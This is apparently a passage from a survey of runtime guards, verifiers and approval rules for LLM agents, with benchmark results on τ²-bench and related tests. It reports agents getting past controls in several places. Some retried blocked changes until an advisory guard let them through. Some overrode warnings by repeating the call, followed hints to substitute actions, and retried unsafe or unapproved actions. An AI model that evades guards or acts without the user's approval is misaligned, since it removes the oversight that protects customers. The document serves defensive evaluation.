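Putting the graph in the agent's prompt did not improve its results on acting tasks in any domain, and in retail the agent passed nine fewer tasks overall. The test removed several parts at once, so it can't show whether the separate model, the saved position or the regular advice matters most. For this agent, it does rule out the simplest alternative, which is to put the graph in the prompt and leave out those parts.

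Kang and colleagues also checked whether telecom agents that reached the right result had followed the required procedure. Two of them independently wrote the rules for this check, then reconciled them. Across 160 runs, the agent completed the task and followed every applicable step in 17.5% without a guard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Even with PolicyGuide, the agent broke the procedure in 52 of its 142 successful runs. An agent with the graph only in its prompt completed fewer tasks, but followed the procedure in 63 of its 78 successful runs. The graph may therefore help an agent act in the right order even when it doesn't help it complete the task.

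These results are for the advisory version of PolicyGuide described earlier, which doesn't strictly block the agent. In a stress test, it let through every blocked change that Kang and colleagues immediately retried. The system also lets the agent continue if the verifier fails. The scores therefore show how much advice helps an agent that mostly follows it, but not whether PolicyGuide can stop an agent that doesn't.

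### Time, money and mistakes

PolicyGuard queries its verifier only when the agent proposes a change, a little more than once per task on average. PolicyGuide queries its verifier about 7 to 11 times per task, and each response is long because the verifier works through the graph.

| System and agent | Average time per task | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 | 32 s → 45 s | About 1 cent |
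| PolicyGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 s → 58 s | About 2 cents |
| PolicyGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 s → 112 s | Under 1 cent |
| PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4, retail | 35 s → 194 s | 34 cents |

PolicyGuide also increased running time by a factor of 5.5 to 5.8 in the other two domains, and in telecom it cost 56 cents per task. That may be acceptable for a complicated repair, but a customer asking for a simple refund would notice the wait.

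A smaller verifier reduces the delay. When GPT 5.4-mini checked a GPT 5.4 agent, the median check took 2.6 seconds instead of 7.9, and average task time was almost the same as with no guard. The agent's pass^4 was 0.52, about halfway between its scores with no guard and with the full-size verifier.

Yu and colleagues compared their own version of the PolicyGuard verifier with the deterministic gate in NOMOS. The verifier added 74% to running time, and task success did not differ significantly. When they used a local model as the verifier, pass^5 was 16 points lower than with the gate, a significant difference. A verifier is therefore hard to justify for rules that a gate can check. A builder can run the gate first and query the verifier only about the remaining rules, such as a requirement that the agent offer insurance.

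Verifiers also wrongly approve some actions and wrongly reject others. One Gemini verifier rejected the reply "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because it wasn't the single word "yes". The agent passed that task in all four trials without the verifier, but only once with it. In another case, the customer had already declined insurance, but the verifier required a new offer with the price and benefits.

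However, a Sonnet verifier accepted the agent's statement that a gift card would cover a fare difference, a claim the NOMOS gate would have ignored. The booking system refused the payment because the card's balance was too low. Using a stronger judge doesn't remove the problem. One frontier model that Yu and colleagues audited accepted six retail calls made before the agent had authenticated the customer.

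### Training a guard for the job

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide use general-purpose models with special instructions. A company could instead train a smaller model to judge tool calls and run it on its own hardware. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a system at Amazon Web Services that generates the training data:

1. A program fills in a rule template for a simulated application, such as "each transfer must not exceed $500".
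2. A model writes a user request designed to lead to a call that either follows or breaks the rule.
3. An agent that hasn't seen the policy proposes a call, which runs in a simulation that the system can reset.
4. Another model labels the call using the policy and the recorded result, and a program checks the encoded rule.
5. The guard trains on equal numbers of compliant and violating calls, including ones it previously misjudged.

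The researchers repeated this for ten rounds with Qwen3-14B, adding request-writing strategies that had caused the guard to err. At runtime, the guard receives only the information available before the call runs. Every violating call in the tests used a permitted tool, so the guard couldn't succeed by learning a list of banned tools.

The first figure in each cell below is for new scenarios similar to those in training, and the second is for scenarios from groups not in the training data. An episode counts as a violation if at least one forbidden call ran.

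| Set-up | Episodes with a violation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% / 14.5% | 5.2% / 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The trained guard let through about 40% fewer violations than a much stronger agent that had the policy in its prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Part of its improvement over the untrained version came from being stricter, which also made it refuse more legitimate requests. Haiku did almost as well on the familiar scenarios without training on these policies.

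This experiment provides little evidence about checking consent or insurance offers, because Shang and colleagues used synthetic rules that each apply to a single call, such as amount limits and access to one's own records. Once someone had encoded these rules, a program could check them all, and the researchers used one to do so when they built the tests. They did not measure whether agents completed their tasks. On VIOLA, a separate benchmark of multi-agent runs, the trained guard wrongly blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 compliant runs. Those runs averaged about 15 calls, so even a modest error rate per call could lead to a wrongly blocked call in most runs.

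### Google's judge-model policies

Companies can already buy a verifier as part of a cloud service. Google's semantic governance policies were available to customers as an early preview in November 2026. An administrator writes rules in ordinary English, for one tool or for everything an agent does. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a language model interprets the rules each time the agent proposes a call, and the service does not translate them into a policy language.

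The check takes place in a gateway between the agent and its model:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. The gateway holds the response and sends the call, the rules, the tool list and the conversation to the judge model.
3. The judge checks that the call matches what the user asked for and that it follows the rules.
4. If both checks pass, the response continues to the agent. If either fails, the agent receives a denial message and the call doesn't run.

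Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, gives the example of a finance team whose rule allows unreleased quarterly results to be sent only to company addresses. The judge lets the agent email them to the company's controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. A program could check the address, but would have trouble recognising unreleased results if the agent paraphrased them. Other examples in Google's documentation, such as refusing automated refunds above $75, only require comparing two numbers, which a gate can do.

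The judge can only use facts it receives. In the finance example, it needs the date of the earnings release. Google advises putting such facts in the agent's instructions. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Pogorelec, warned that verdicts may vary and recommended trying the policies in dry-run mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them, before turning on blocking.

The sample set-up in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* fails closed, but the service doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Many chat products stream replies so users don't have to wait. A company that adds these policies to such an agent must turn off streaming, or the agent's calls will run without this check.

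## Handling refused calls, retries and outdated approvals

When a gate or verifier refuses a tool call, the user's request is still open and the agent has to do something next. The host has six main options:

- Stop the run. This suits an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous, but it can leave a job half done.
- Deny the call without a reason. This gives the agent no help in getting round the rule, but leaves it to guess what went wrong.
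- Deny the call with the rule and a hint. This suits problems the agent can fix, such as a missing lookup.
- Repair the call automatically. This is quick, but is only suitable when the change is easy to undo or the user doesn't mind which valid option the program picks.
- Ask the user. This suits actions that are hard to undo, when the user can supply the missing approval or detail.
- Hand over to a person. This is slow and takes staff time, so it suits serious cases that neither the rules nor the user can settle.

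The choice depends partly on whether the agent can fix the problem. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 calls that LeanGuard's policy refused on τ²-bench by the fix each one needed. The last column adds a reasonable response for each type of fix.

| Fix needed | Refused calls | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| One of the agent's own tools, usually instead of one on the customer's phone | 534 | Say which tools the agent may use |
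| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | Name the step |
| Different argument values | 252 | Explain the limit or propose a repaired call |
| None, because the action is already done | 191 | Say that it is done |
| The customer's approval | 185 | Ask the customer |
| None, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | Tell the customer, or hand over to a person |

In about a fifth of these cases, no revised call would have been right. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) likewise advises that an agent stop calling the tool and tell the user when it gets a permission error, which it can't fix.

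When the host asks for approval, it should tell the user what can't be undone. In *POLAR* (2026), a program words the question according to the risk. The question names the action's outside effect or the resource it would use up, and otherwise warns that the agent can't safely undo the action.

Stopping can itself do harm. Elkoussy and Perez point out that ending a run partway through a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, an agent that cancels a customer's old flight and stops before booking the new one leaves the customer with no flight. Handing the task to a person is better here, because they can finish or undo it.

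### Whether an explanation helps

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with bare denials and with feedback that stated the broken rule and gave a hint. They counted an action as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and the action then ran. Feedback raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions (p = 0.02). Agents repeated the same call and had it refused again after 30% of bare denials, compared with 22% of denials with feedback.

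| Model | Task success, bare denial | Task success, feedback | Recovered actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.4% | 45.3% | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 66.9% | 72.7% | 8 → 13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 79.5% | 82.4% | 9 → 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.9% | 83.1% | 9 → 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.9% | 71.2% | 3 → 10 |

Task success rose for four of the five models, but the overall rise of two points, or about 28 more solved tasks, could be chance (p = 0.13). Extra recoveries explain only part of the rise, since the number of solved tasks that included a recovery increased by only 10, from 25 to 35.

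With feedback, the largest model recovered more actions but solved fewer tasks. It solved 43 tasks only with bare denials and 30 only with feedback. In 35 of those 43, the agent with feedback never had a call refused, so feedback can't have caused the failure. The simulated customer's replies varied, so two conversations could diverge before any refusal. Among tasks where at least one of the two agents had a call refused, the model solved 13 only with bare denials and 9 only with feedback, a difference well within chance (p = 0.52).

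An explanation can also help an agent stop retrying when it should. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested four small open-weight models that proposed changes to computing systems. After the agent read the data, another process changed it in a way that made the proposed action unsafe, so the host blocked it. When the host reported only that the data's version had changed, and supplied a copy that might be out of date, agents tried again in 48.2% of cases. Supplying the current data reduced this to 26.6%. Reporting that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition and its current value reduced it to 1.6%. Retrying was wrong in every case, so the test didn't measure whether these messages would also discourage useful retries.

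According to *From Denial to Detour* (2026), a recovery hint can lead an agent to a substitute for the refused call. A hint should therefore name only the missing requirement, such as the customer's approval, without suggesting a way around it.

### Repairing the call

Feedback leaves the agent to work out a new call. Sankar and colleagues also built a search that looks for one in Lean, without using the model. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. The agent proposes to spend 70 more, and the gate refuses because the total would be 130. The search then works as follows:

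1. It takes a list of up to 32 possible changes to the arguments, in order of preference.
2. For each one, it checks whether the change preserves what the user wanted. Here, the task has to allow a smaller amount.
3. It tries to prove that the policy permits the changed call. Spending 40 would bring the total to exactly 100, so the proof succeeds.
4. It returns the first change that passes both checks, along with the proof.

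If the 70 units were the price of a single item, 40 wouldn't buy it. The second step would have to rule out the repair, so someone must first specify which changes are acceptable.

The search repaired 88 of the 252 calls denied because of their argument values, taking a median of 2 milliseconds. Of the repaired calls, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change with a card instead of a travel certificate.

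Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded denials after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a repair and the effect on task success is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The difference is encouraging, but agents that found the right call unaided may already have been doing better.

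If the customer agreed to the original arguments, the host should ask them to approve the repaired call before running it, because a proof that the policy permits the call doesn't show that the customer wants it.

### Warnings the agent can override

Elkoussy and Perez tested a softer response called block-and-warn. The host blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but if the agent's next call is identical, the host runs it. They compared block-and-warn with no enforcement and with soft-block, which ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

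Seven models carried out procedures built from 12 patterns, such as loops and branches, using tools that did simple arithmetic. The procedures needed between 2 and 50 tool calls, and each model made 360 runs in each setting. The compliance score for a run is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules)

If the rules have a total weight of 16 and an agent breaks one with a weight of 4, its score is 0.75. Rules about the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight.

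| Model | Compliance, no enforcement → block-and-warn | Correct answers, no enforcement → block-and-warn | Correct answers, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 → 0.717 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 → 0.961 | 50.8% → 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 → 0.829 | 43.3% → 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 → 0.867 | 55.6% → 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 → 0.896 | 98.9% → 84.2% | 91.1% |
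| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 → 0.823 | 94.4% → 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 → 0.891 | 82.8% → 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but also reduced correct answers for five. Average accuracy still rose by about two points because of large gains by Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Soft-block reduced accuracy for every model.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show why the two measures can move in opposite directions. Without enforcement, the model usually got the right answer without following the procedure, and block-and-warn lowered its accuracy by 23 points. Builders should therefore enforce a procedure where the steps themselves matter, as with an identity check, and leave the agent free where the steps are just one way to reach an answer.

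The models overrode only about 2.4% of warnings. An override is harmless with arithmetic tools, but with a payment tool it would let an agent make a forbidden payment by repeating the call. Block-and-warn is therefore unsuitable for state-changing calls that are hard to undo.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, which could reduce the number of refused calls. Compliance made up half of the training reward, while correct answers and similarity to a reference trace each made up a quarter. After training on 300 short examples, the model's compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2%. On 39 tasks with patterns left out of training, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. Because the reward combined three measures, these gains can't be attributed to the compliance score alone.

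### One approval for one attempt

When a user approves an action, the host has to decide what the approval covers. In Yu and colleagues' gate, a confirmation is good for one attempt, even if the attempt fails. They describe an airline run in which this mattered:

1. The customer confirms a booking.
2. The agent submits it, and the gate allows the call and marks the confirmation as used.
3. The booking tool rejects the call because of a data-format error.
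4. The agent submits the same booking again without asking the customer.
5. The gate refuses because there is no unused confirmation.
6. The agent tells the customer that it can't complete the booking and transfers the conversation to a human.

The refusal protects the customer because an agent that retries on its own may also change the details, even though the customer wanted exactly this booking. Suppose the tool had instead rejected the booking because the fare had risen from $300 to $380, and the agent had corrected the price and tried again. If the customer's original approval still counted, they would pay $80 more than agreed.

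An approval tied to the exact arguments can't be used for a changed booking. If it is also valid for only one attempt, the agent can't use it to repeat an identical booking, which matters if the first one went through after all. LeanGuard applies both limits. *Agenra* (2026) describes permits that have the same limits and are used up even if the call fails.

Some systems turn each approval into a token that a tool accepts only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that the system can still issue a new token for the same approval. The host therefore has to mark the approval itself as used.

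How much a strict rule disrupts a task depends on how the agent handles the refusal. The gate's error message quoted the policy's confirmation requirement, but the agent gave up without asking the customer again. A hint to ask again might have saved the booking.

### Retrying when the outcome is unknown

A format error usually means nothing happened, but after a timeout the booking may exist even though the agent never received a reply. LeanGuard records each call before it runs and does not automatically retry a call whose outcome is unknown. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that checks whether the intended result already exists and allows a retry only if it doesn't.

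Another safeguard is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a tool recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The host should attach the key, because a model may choose the wrong one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and a second key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times.

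### One "yes" for several actions

Single-use approvals are awkward when a customer agrees to several changes at once. Suppose an agent lists an address change and an exchange, and the customer says yes. Yu and colleagues read the policy as applying that answer only to the first change, so the agent must ask again before making the second. The answer covers both changes under the rival reading.

Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of 160 calls. Its verdicts differed from those of their rule-based checker on 77, and 24 of those differences were about this question. The choice also affects the violation rates a tester reports.

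Asking the customer again before the second change protects them if the first change affects its price or availability, but it will seem pointless to someone who has just approved both. The host can avoid asking again by turning one "yes" into a separate approval for each listed action, tied to that action's arguments and valid for one attempt. The agent can then make both changes, but it can't repeat either or add a third.

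### Approvals that go out of date

An unused approval for the exact action can still be out of date if the facts change before the call runs. The simplest protection is to refuse the call whenever the data has changed, but many changes don't affect whether the action is safe.

Zheng and colleagues compared three guards on 16 operations in a database, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. In one case, the agent reads that a snapshot of some data has passed validation and asks to put it into use. Another process then changes something just before the agent's call takes effect:

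| Change | Refuse if anything changed | Refuse if this record changed | Recheck the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| An audit field in the snapshot's record changes | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| A process writes a note elsewhere | Refuses | Allows | Allows |

Each of the three guards checked 3,520 calls. A change had made the action unsafe in 1,600 of them and was harmless in another 1,600. All three guards stopped every unsafe action, but they differed greatly in how many safe ones they refused.

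| Guard | Refusals after harmless changes | Share of all refusals that were needed | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything changed | 100% | 50% | 29.0% |
| This record changed | 80% | 56% | 38.1% |
| Recheck the conditions | 0% | 100% | 74.4% |

Zheng and colleagues fixed the mix of harmful and harmless changes in advance, so these figures don't predict how often a working system would need to refuse. In a separate test, 16 processes changed data continually. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, unnecessary refusals by the guard that watches the record rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts.

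Rechecking conditions works only for conditions that someone has written down. In tests of five hazards missing from the list, such as an expired approval, the guard that rechecks conditions let every unsafe action through. The guard that watches the record caught three of the five. Watching the record is therefore a reasonable choice for rare and irreversible actions, where asking again is little trouble. Rechecking conditions is better for records that change constantly, provided the list of conditions is thorough.

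Some models wrote the wrong version number in their proposals, so 4.9% of calls led to unsafe changes when the guard compared the record with that number. No calls led to unsafe changes when the guard used the number the host had saved from the agent's original read.

The permission check also has to be part of the same database operation as the change. When the host checked permission in a separate system first, someone could withdraw it before the change, and 9.1% of calls were unsafe.

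For a flight booking, the host could store the fare, dates and payment card with the customer's approval and recheck them as it books. If another passenger has taken a seat but other seats remain, the booking can go ahead. If the fare has risen, the agent should ask the customer again.

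## Measuring whether the layer reduces failures

A low violation rate doesn't show that a constraint layer is useful, because a layer that refused every call would have a rate of zero. Zheng and colleagues replayed the same 1,152 proposals from a small model, Qwen3-4B, through each of their three guards and with no guard.

| Guard | Unsafe changes | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 58.3% |
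| Refuse if anything changed | 0% | 34.9% |
| Refuse if this record changed | 0% | 43.2% |
| Recheck the safety conditions | 0% | 76.6% |

Two of the guards resulted in fewer safe completions than no guard. Rechecking can do better than no guard, partly because the measure counts a correct final state even when another process produced it.

A tester therefore needs several measures, since each can mislead when used alone:

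| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of executed state-changing calls that break the policy | It falls if the agent stops acting, and it covers only the rules the tester encoded |
| Task success | Share of runs that reach the expected result | It includes runs that broke a rule on the way |
| pass^k | Chance of success in all of k trials | An agent that always refuses is perfectly consistent |
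| Safe completion | Share of runs that succeed with no violation | It rises with every refusal on tasks where refusing is the right answer |
| Actions per run | Average number of executed state-changing calls | A fall can mean prevented harm or lost work |
| Warranted refusals | Share of refused calls that the policy forbids | It leaves out forbidden calls that the layer allowed |

### The NOMOS test

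Yu and colleagues report all six for NOMOS, or enough to work them out. They ran the same agent on τ²-bench with and without the gate, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks and four times on each of the 114 retail tasks. Gemma 4 26B played both the agent and the customer. Yu and colleagues then counted violations in the recordings, using scoring rules they had written by hand.

They counted only state-changing calls, because harmless lookups would dilute the rate. *SABER* (2025), a study of failures on the original τ-bench, supports this choice. Across three models, each additional deviation in the number of state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks.

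| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| State-changing calls per run | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Successful runs with a violation | 17 | 0 | 52 | 11 |
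| Safe completion | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

On airline tasks, the violation rate fell 26-fold, but the agent made a third as many changes. The rate describes only the changes the agent made, and the gate had refused 226 attempts. The unguarded agent made 119 changes that broke no rule and the guarded agent made 113, so nearly all of the lost changes were violations. In retail, compliant changes rose from 423 to 542.

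Safe completion is the share of runs that succeed without a violation. Of the 250 unguarded airline runs, 98 succeeded, but 17 of those contained a violation, so the safe completion rate was 32.4% (81 runs). With the gate, 119 runs succeeded, none with a violation, which raised the rate to 47.6%. The gain is 15.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.2 to 24.0.

Task success alone can miss the gate's benefit, as it did in the retail domain. There, the gate lowered task success by 2.2 points (interval −7.9 to 3.5), which could easily be chance. But more than a fifth of the unguarded agent's successes included a violation that the benchmark's scorer had not penalised. Counting only successes without violations, the gate added 6.8 points (interval 2.0 to 11.8). In the airline domain, a forbidden change usually leaves the final database wrong, so the task fails, and preventing the change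 also raises ordinary task success.

Yu and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling whole tasks, because repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Airline rules compiled by a stronger model gave 46.4% task success, compared with 47.6% for Gemma's rules. Fifty tasks is a small sample, and they estimate that a comparison like this has a margin of about 5 points either way for single runs and 10 points for pass^5, so it can't rank two similar gates.

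### Success that comes from refusing

Even safe completion overstates a gate's benefit on airline tasks, because an agent that makes no changes can pass up to 48% of them, about the same as the guarded agent's 47.6%.

The gate's results with another agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, make the problem clearer. Safe completion rose from 18.4% to 46.8%, a larger gain than Gemma's. But the guarded Llama agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs. 117 of those runs counted as safe completions, so at least 89 of them changed nothing. The gate stopped Llama from doing forbidden things, which is valuable, but these figures provide little evidence that Llama could still do the permitted ones.

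Frequent refusals can also produce high consistency. Llama's pass^5 with the gate was 44.0%, close to its single-run success of 46.8%, as one would expect of an agent that nearly always refuses. In *PolicyGuard*'s tests, ToolGuard raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 but lowered its average single-run success.

Evaluations should report success separately for tasks the agent should refuse and tasks it should carry out, as *PolicyGuard* does. A useful gate should raise success on the first kind without lowering it on the second. Yu and colleagues provide a partial substitute for this split, reporting that on tasks where the gate never refused a call, success was no lower than without the gate.

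### Why the scoring rules have to be separate

The doubt about Agent-C's 100% conformance applies to any gate that a tester scores with the rules it enforces.

NOMOS's retail results show how much such a score can hide. The separate rules found 40 violations in the guarded runs:

- 21 broke the refund and exchange clauses that the compiler had missed.
- 14 were changes without a valid confirmation, mostly because the compiled rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address.
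- 5 were changes to an order that the agent had not looked up.

In 39 of the 40 cases, the compiled rules did not cover the clause or the tool, so scoring with those rules would have missed the violation. Yu and colleagues avoided this by writing 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules for scoring. They also tried the handwritten airline rules as a gate, but they never measured a gate's violation rate with the same rules it enforced.

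Separate sets of rules can still contain the same mistake, as the compiled and handwritten rules did on cabin upgrades for basic economy tickets. Ten of the 234 airline violations in the unguarded runs were changes to the cabin alone that broke no other rule. Without them, the baseline falls from 66.3% to 63.5%. It is safer to have someone who has not seen the gate's rules write the scoring rules from the policy.

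### How one reading of "yes" changes the results

Yu and colleagues base their main figures on the stricter reading of the confirmation rule, but they also scored the runs under the looser one. The arrows show the effect of adding the gate.

| | Each change needs its own "yes" | One "yes" covers the list |
|---|---|---|
| Airline violation rate | 66.3% → 2.6% | 36.8% → 2.6% |
| Retail violation rate | 30.8% → 6.9% | 13.6% → 5.3% |
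| Airline safe completion | 32.4% → 47.6% | 35.6% → 47.6% |
| Retail safe completion | 41.0% → 47.8% | 47.1% → 47.8% |

This reading roughly halves the baseline violation rate in both domains, but the gate reduces violations under either reading. In the airline domain, the gate still raises safe completion by 12.0 points. In retail, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points, which could be chance. It shrinks because most of the unguarded agent's "unsafe" successes there were second changes made on a single "yes", which this reading allows.

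A company knows, or can decide, what its own policy means. It should settle on one interpretation before the test, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick the one that makes the results look better.

### Auditing the checker

The scoring program can be wrong too, so Yu and colleagues audited it with the sample of 160 calls mentioned earlier. In each domain, they took 30 calls the program had flagged and 50 it had passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each call without seeing the program's verdict, using the full conversation up to that point and the policy clauses the program covered.

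The judge and the checker agreed on only about half of the calls, which is no better than chance for this sample. That figure alone can't show which of them was unreliable. Yu and colleagues therefore examined the 77 disagreements, using recorded tool results wherever these could settle the facts:

| Cause of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge was wrong about a fact that the record settles | 30 |
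| One "yes" for several changes | 24 |
| Whether the agent had listed the details properly before asking | 19 |
| The checker missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Some of the judge's errors were basic. In four cases, it classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as past the 24-hour limit for cancellation. In seven, it flagged the agent for not checking whether any flights had already been flown, although every flight was in the future. Treating the judge's verdicts as ground truth would have counted the checker's correct decisions as errors.

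The checker missed three violations. One was a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card, and two were exchanges of an item for itself. Yu and colleagues added a rule for each clause these violated and rescored every retail run. The rate without the gate rose from 27.7% to 30.8%, while the rate with the gate more than doubled, from 3.3% to 6.9%. The gate also had no rule for these clauses, so the original scoring had missed violations that the gate let through.

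Given the whole policy, the judge flagged another 14 calls under clauses that the checker did not cover, such as a change of destination. The 2.6% therefore measures compliance with 16 airline clauses, not with the entire policy. This method also examines in detail only the calls on which the judge and the checker disagree, so it can miss errors that they share.

### How many refusals were warranted

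Yu and colleagues replayed the compiled rules over the unguarded recordings to see which calls the gate would have refused. Nearly all of these refusals were warranted by the standard of the handwritten rules, which also refused all 228 of the calls in airline and 153 of the 159 in retail.

They then gave the judge the 109 refusals from runs that had succeeded, where mistaken refusals are most likely. The judge considered 57 of the refused calls permissible, which would mean that fewer than half of the refusals were warranted. Of those 57 cases, 48 concerned whether one "yes" covers several changes. Another six were retail calls made before the agent identified the customer, and the record showed that the gate was right to refuse them. The other three were cabin upgrades that the gate should have allowed.

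The share of warranted refusals therefore depends heavily on who judges them. A builder learns more by grouping the disputed refusals by rule and reading a few for each rule. Here, most of the disputed refusals came from one ambiguous clause, and the clear errors came from one overly broad rule.

### False alarms in recorded runs

Replaying rules over recorded runs can also give a false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo runs recorded from GPT-4o, Kekatos and colleagues' general approval rules raised false alarms on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3% (95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Across the 22 sets of recordings from different models, the rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

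The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals of proposed actions because each run has only one user message, which states the task. The original τ-bench would be a better source for testing approval rules. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gave permission before the agent made a change.

The general rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC. But STAC contains only attacks, so it can't measure false alarms, and a rule that flagged everything would score 100%.

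Even a moderate false-alarm rate can swamp the real alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 100 contains a successful attack, and the rules perform as they did on AgentDojo:

- Correct flags: 0.01 × 0.701 = 0.7% of all runs
- False flags: 0.99 × 0.293 = 29.0% of all runs

Only about one flag in 42 would then be correct. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for choosing which runs people should review, but not for blocking calls.

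A more specific rule did better in banking. The original rule flagged any unapproved payment, while the replacement flagged only payments to recipients not already in the account's records. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, and detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so false alarms fell from 11 runs to 6.

As with NOMOS's replays, a false alarm here does not necessarily mean a failed task, so measuring the effect on task success requires live runs.

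### When the benchmark is wrong

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a correct gate look harmful. According to Princeton HAL, an agent leaderboard, some answers in the original airline tasks require the agent to cancel flights that the policy does not allow it to cancel, or to issue certificates when the required conditions are not met. A gate that enforces the policy will cause the agent to fail those tasks.

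A benchmark can also credit a layer for blocking a legitimate action. In one airline task, the agent was supposed to refuse to change a basic economy booking. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights. Anthropic's announcement, as quoted by dave-engineer.pages.dev (2025), called this a legitimate solution, but the benchmark counted it as a failure. NOMOS's overly broad rule would have blocked the upgrade, and the benchmark would have counted that as a success.

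Sierra credits many of the corrections in τ³-bench to outside audits, particularly one by Amazon. The release includes more than 75 task fixes, according to Future AGI, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems.

Similar faults are common in other tests of rule-following. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks, not including τ-bench, and found faults in both directions:

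- A scorer for tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. Fixing this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.
- A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allowed at most one hour between requests, but its checker accepted gaps of up to 24 hours.
- PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a model can spot policy violations, contained 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. No guard that gives consistent answers could get them all right.

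Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks deliberately and often checked selected cases, so their findings don't show how common such errors are overall. The findings do suggest testing a gate by running the same version of the benchmark with and without it, then reading every task that the gate appears to have broken.

### Whether better models remove the need

Even without a layer, stronger models follow policies better. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of runs and scored 0.936 out of 1 for compliance on the 26 airline tasks left after faulty ones were removed. The most accurate agent in Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* succeeded in 83.1% of runs. On the original 50 tasks, 13 agents that Princeton HAL lists had compliance scores from 0.59 to 0.95, and the least compliant agent was also the least accurate.

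Models newer than GPT-5.5 are now available and may do better. But success on these tasks does not guarantee that the agent followed the procedure. On acting tasks, *PolicyGuard* measured the share of an agent's changes that it made after skipping a required lookup. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three main agents tested, the share was 14.7% without a guard and 4.2% with one. For GPT 5.4, it was 33.8% without a guard and 29.1% with one.

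Agents also fail more often on harder tasks. When Sierra introduced its banking tasks in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, succeeded on about 25% of them. It had to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, but even when given the right documents, it succeeded only about 40% of the time. These figures measure task success, so they don't show how many failures a constraint layer could prevent.

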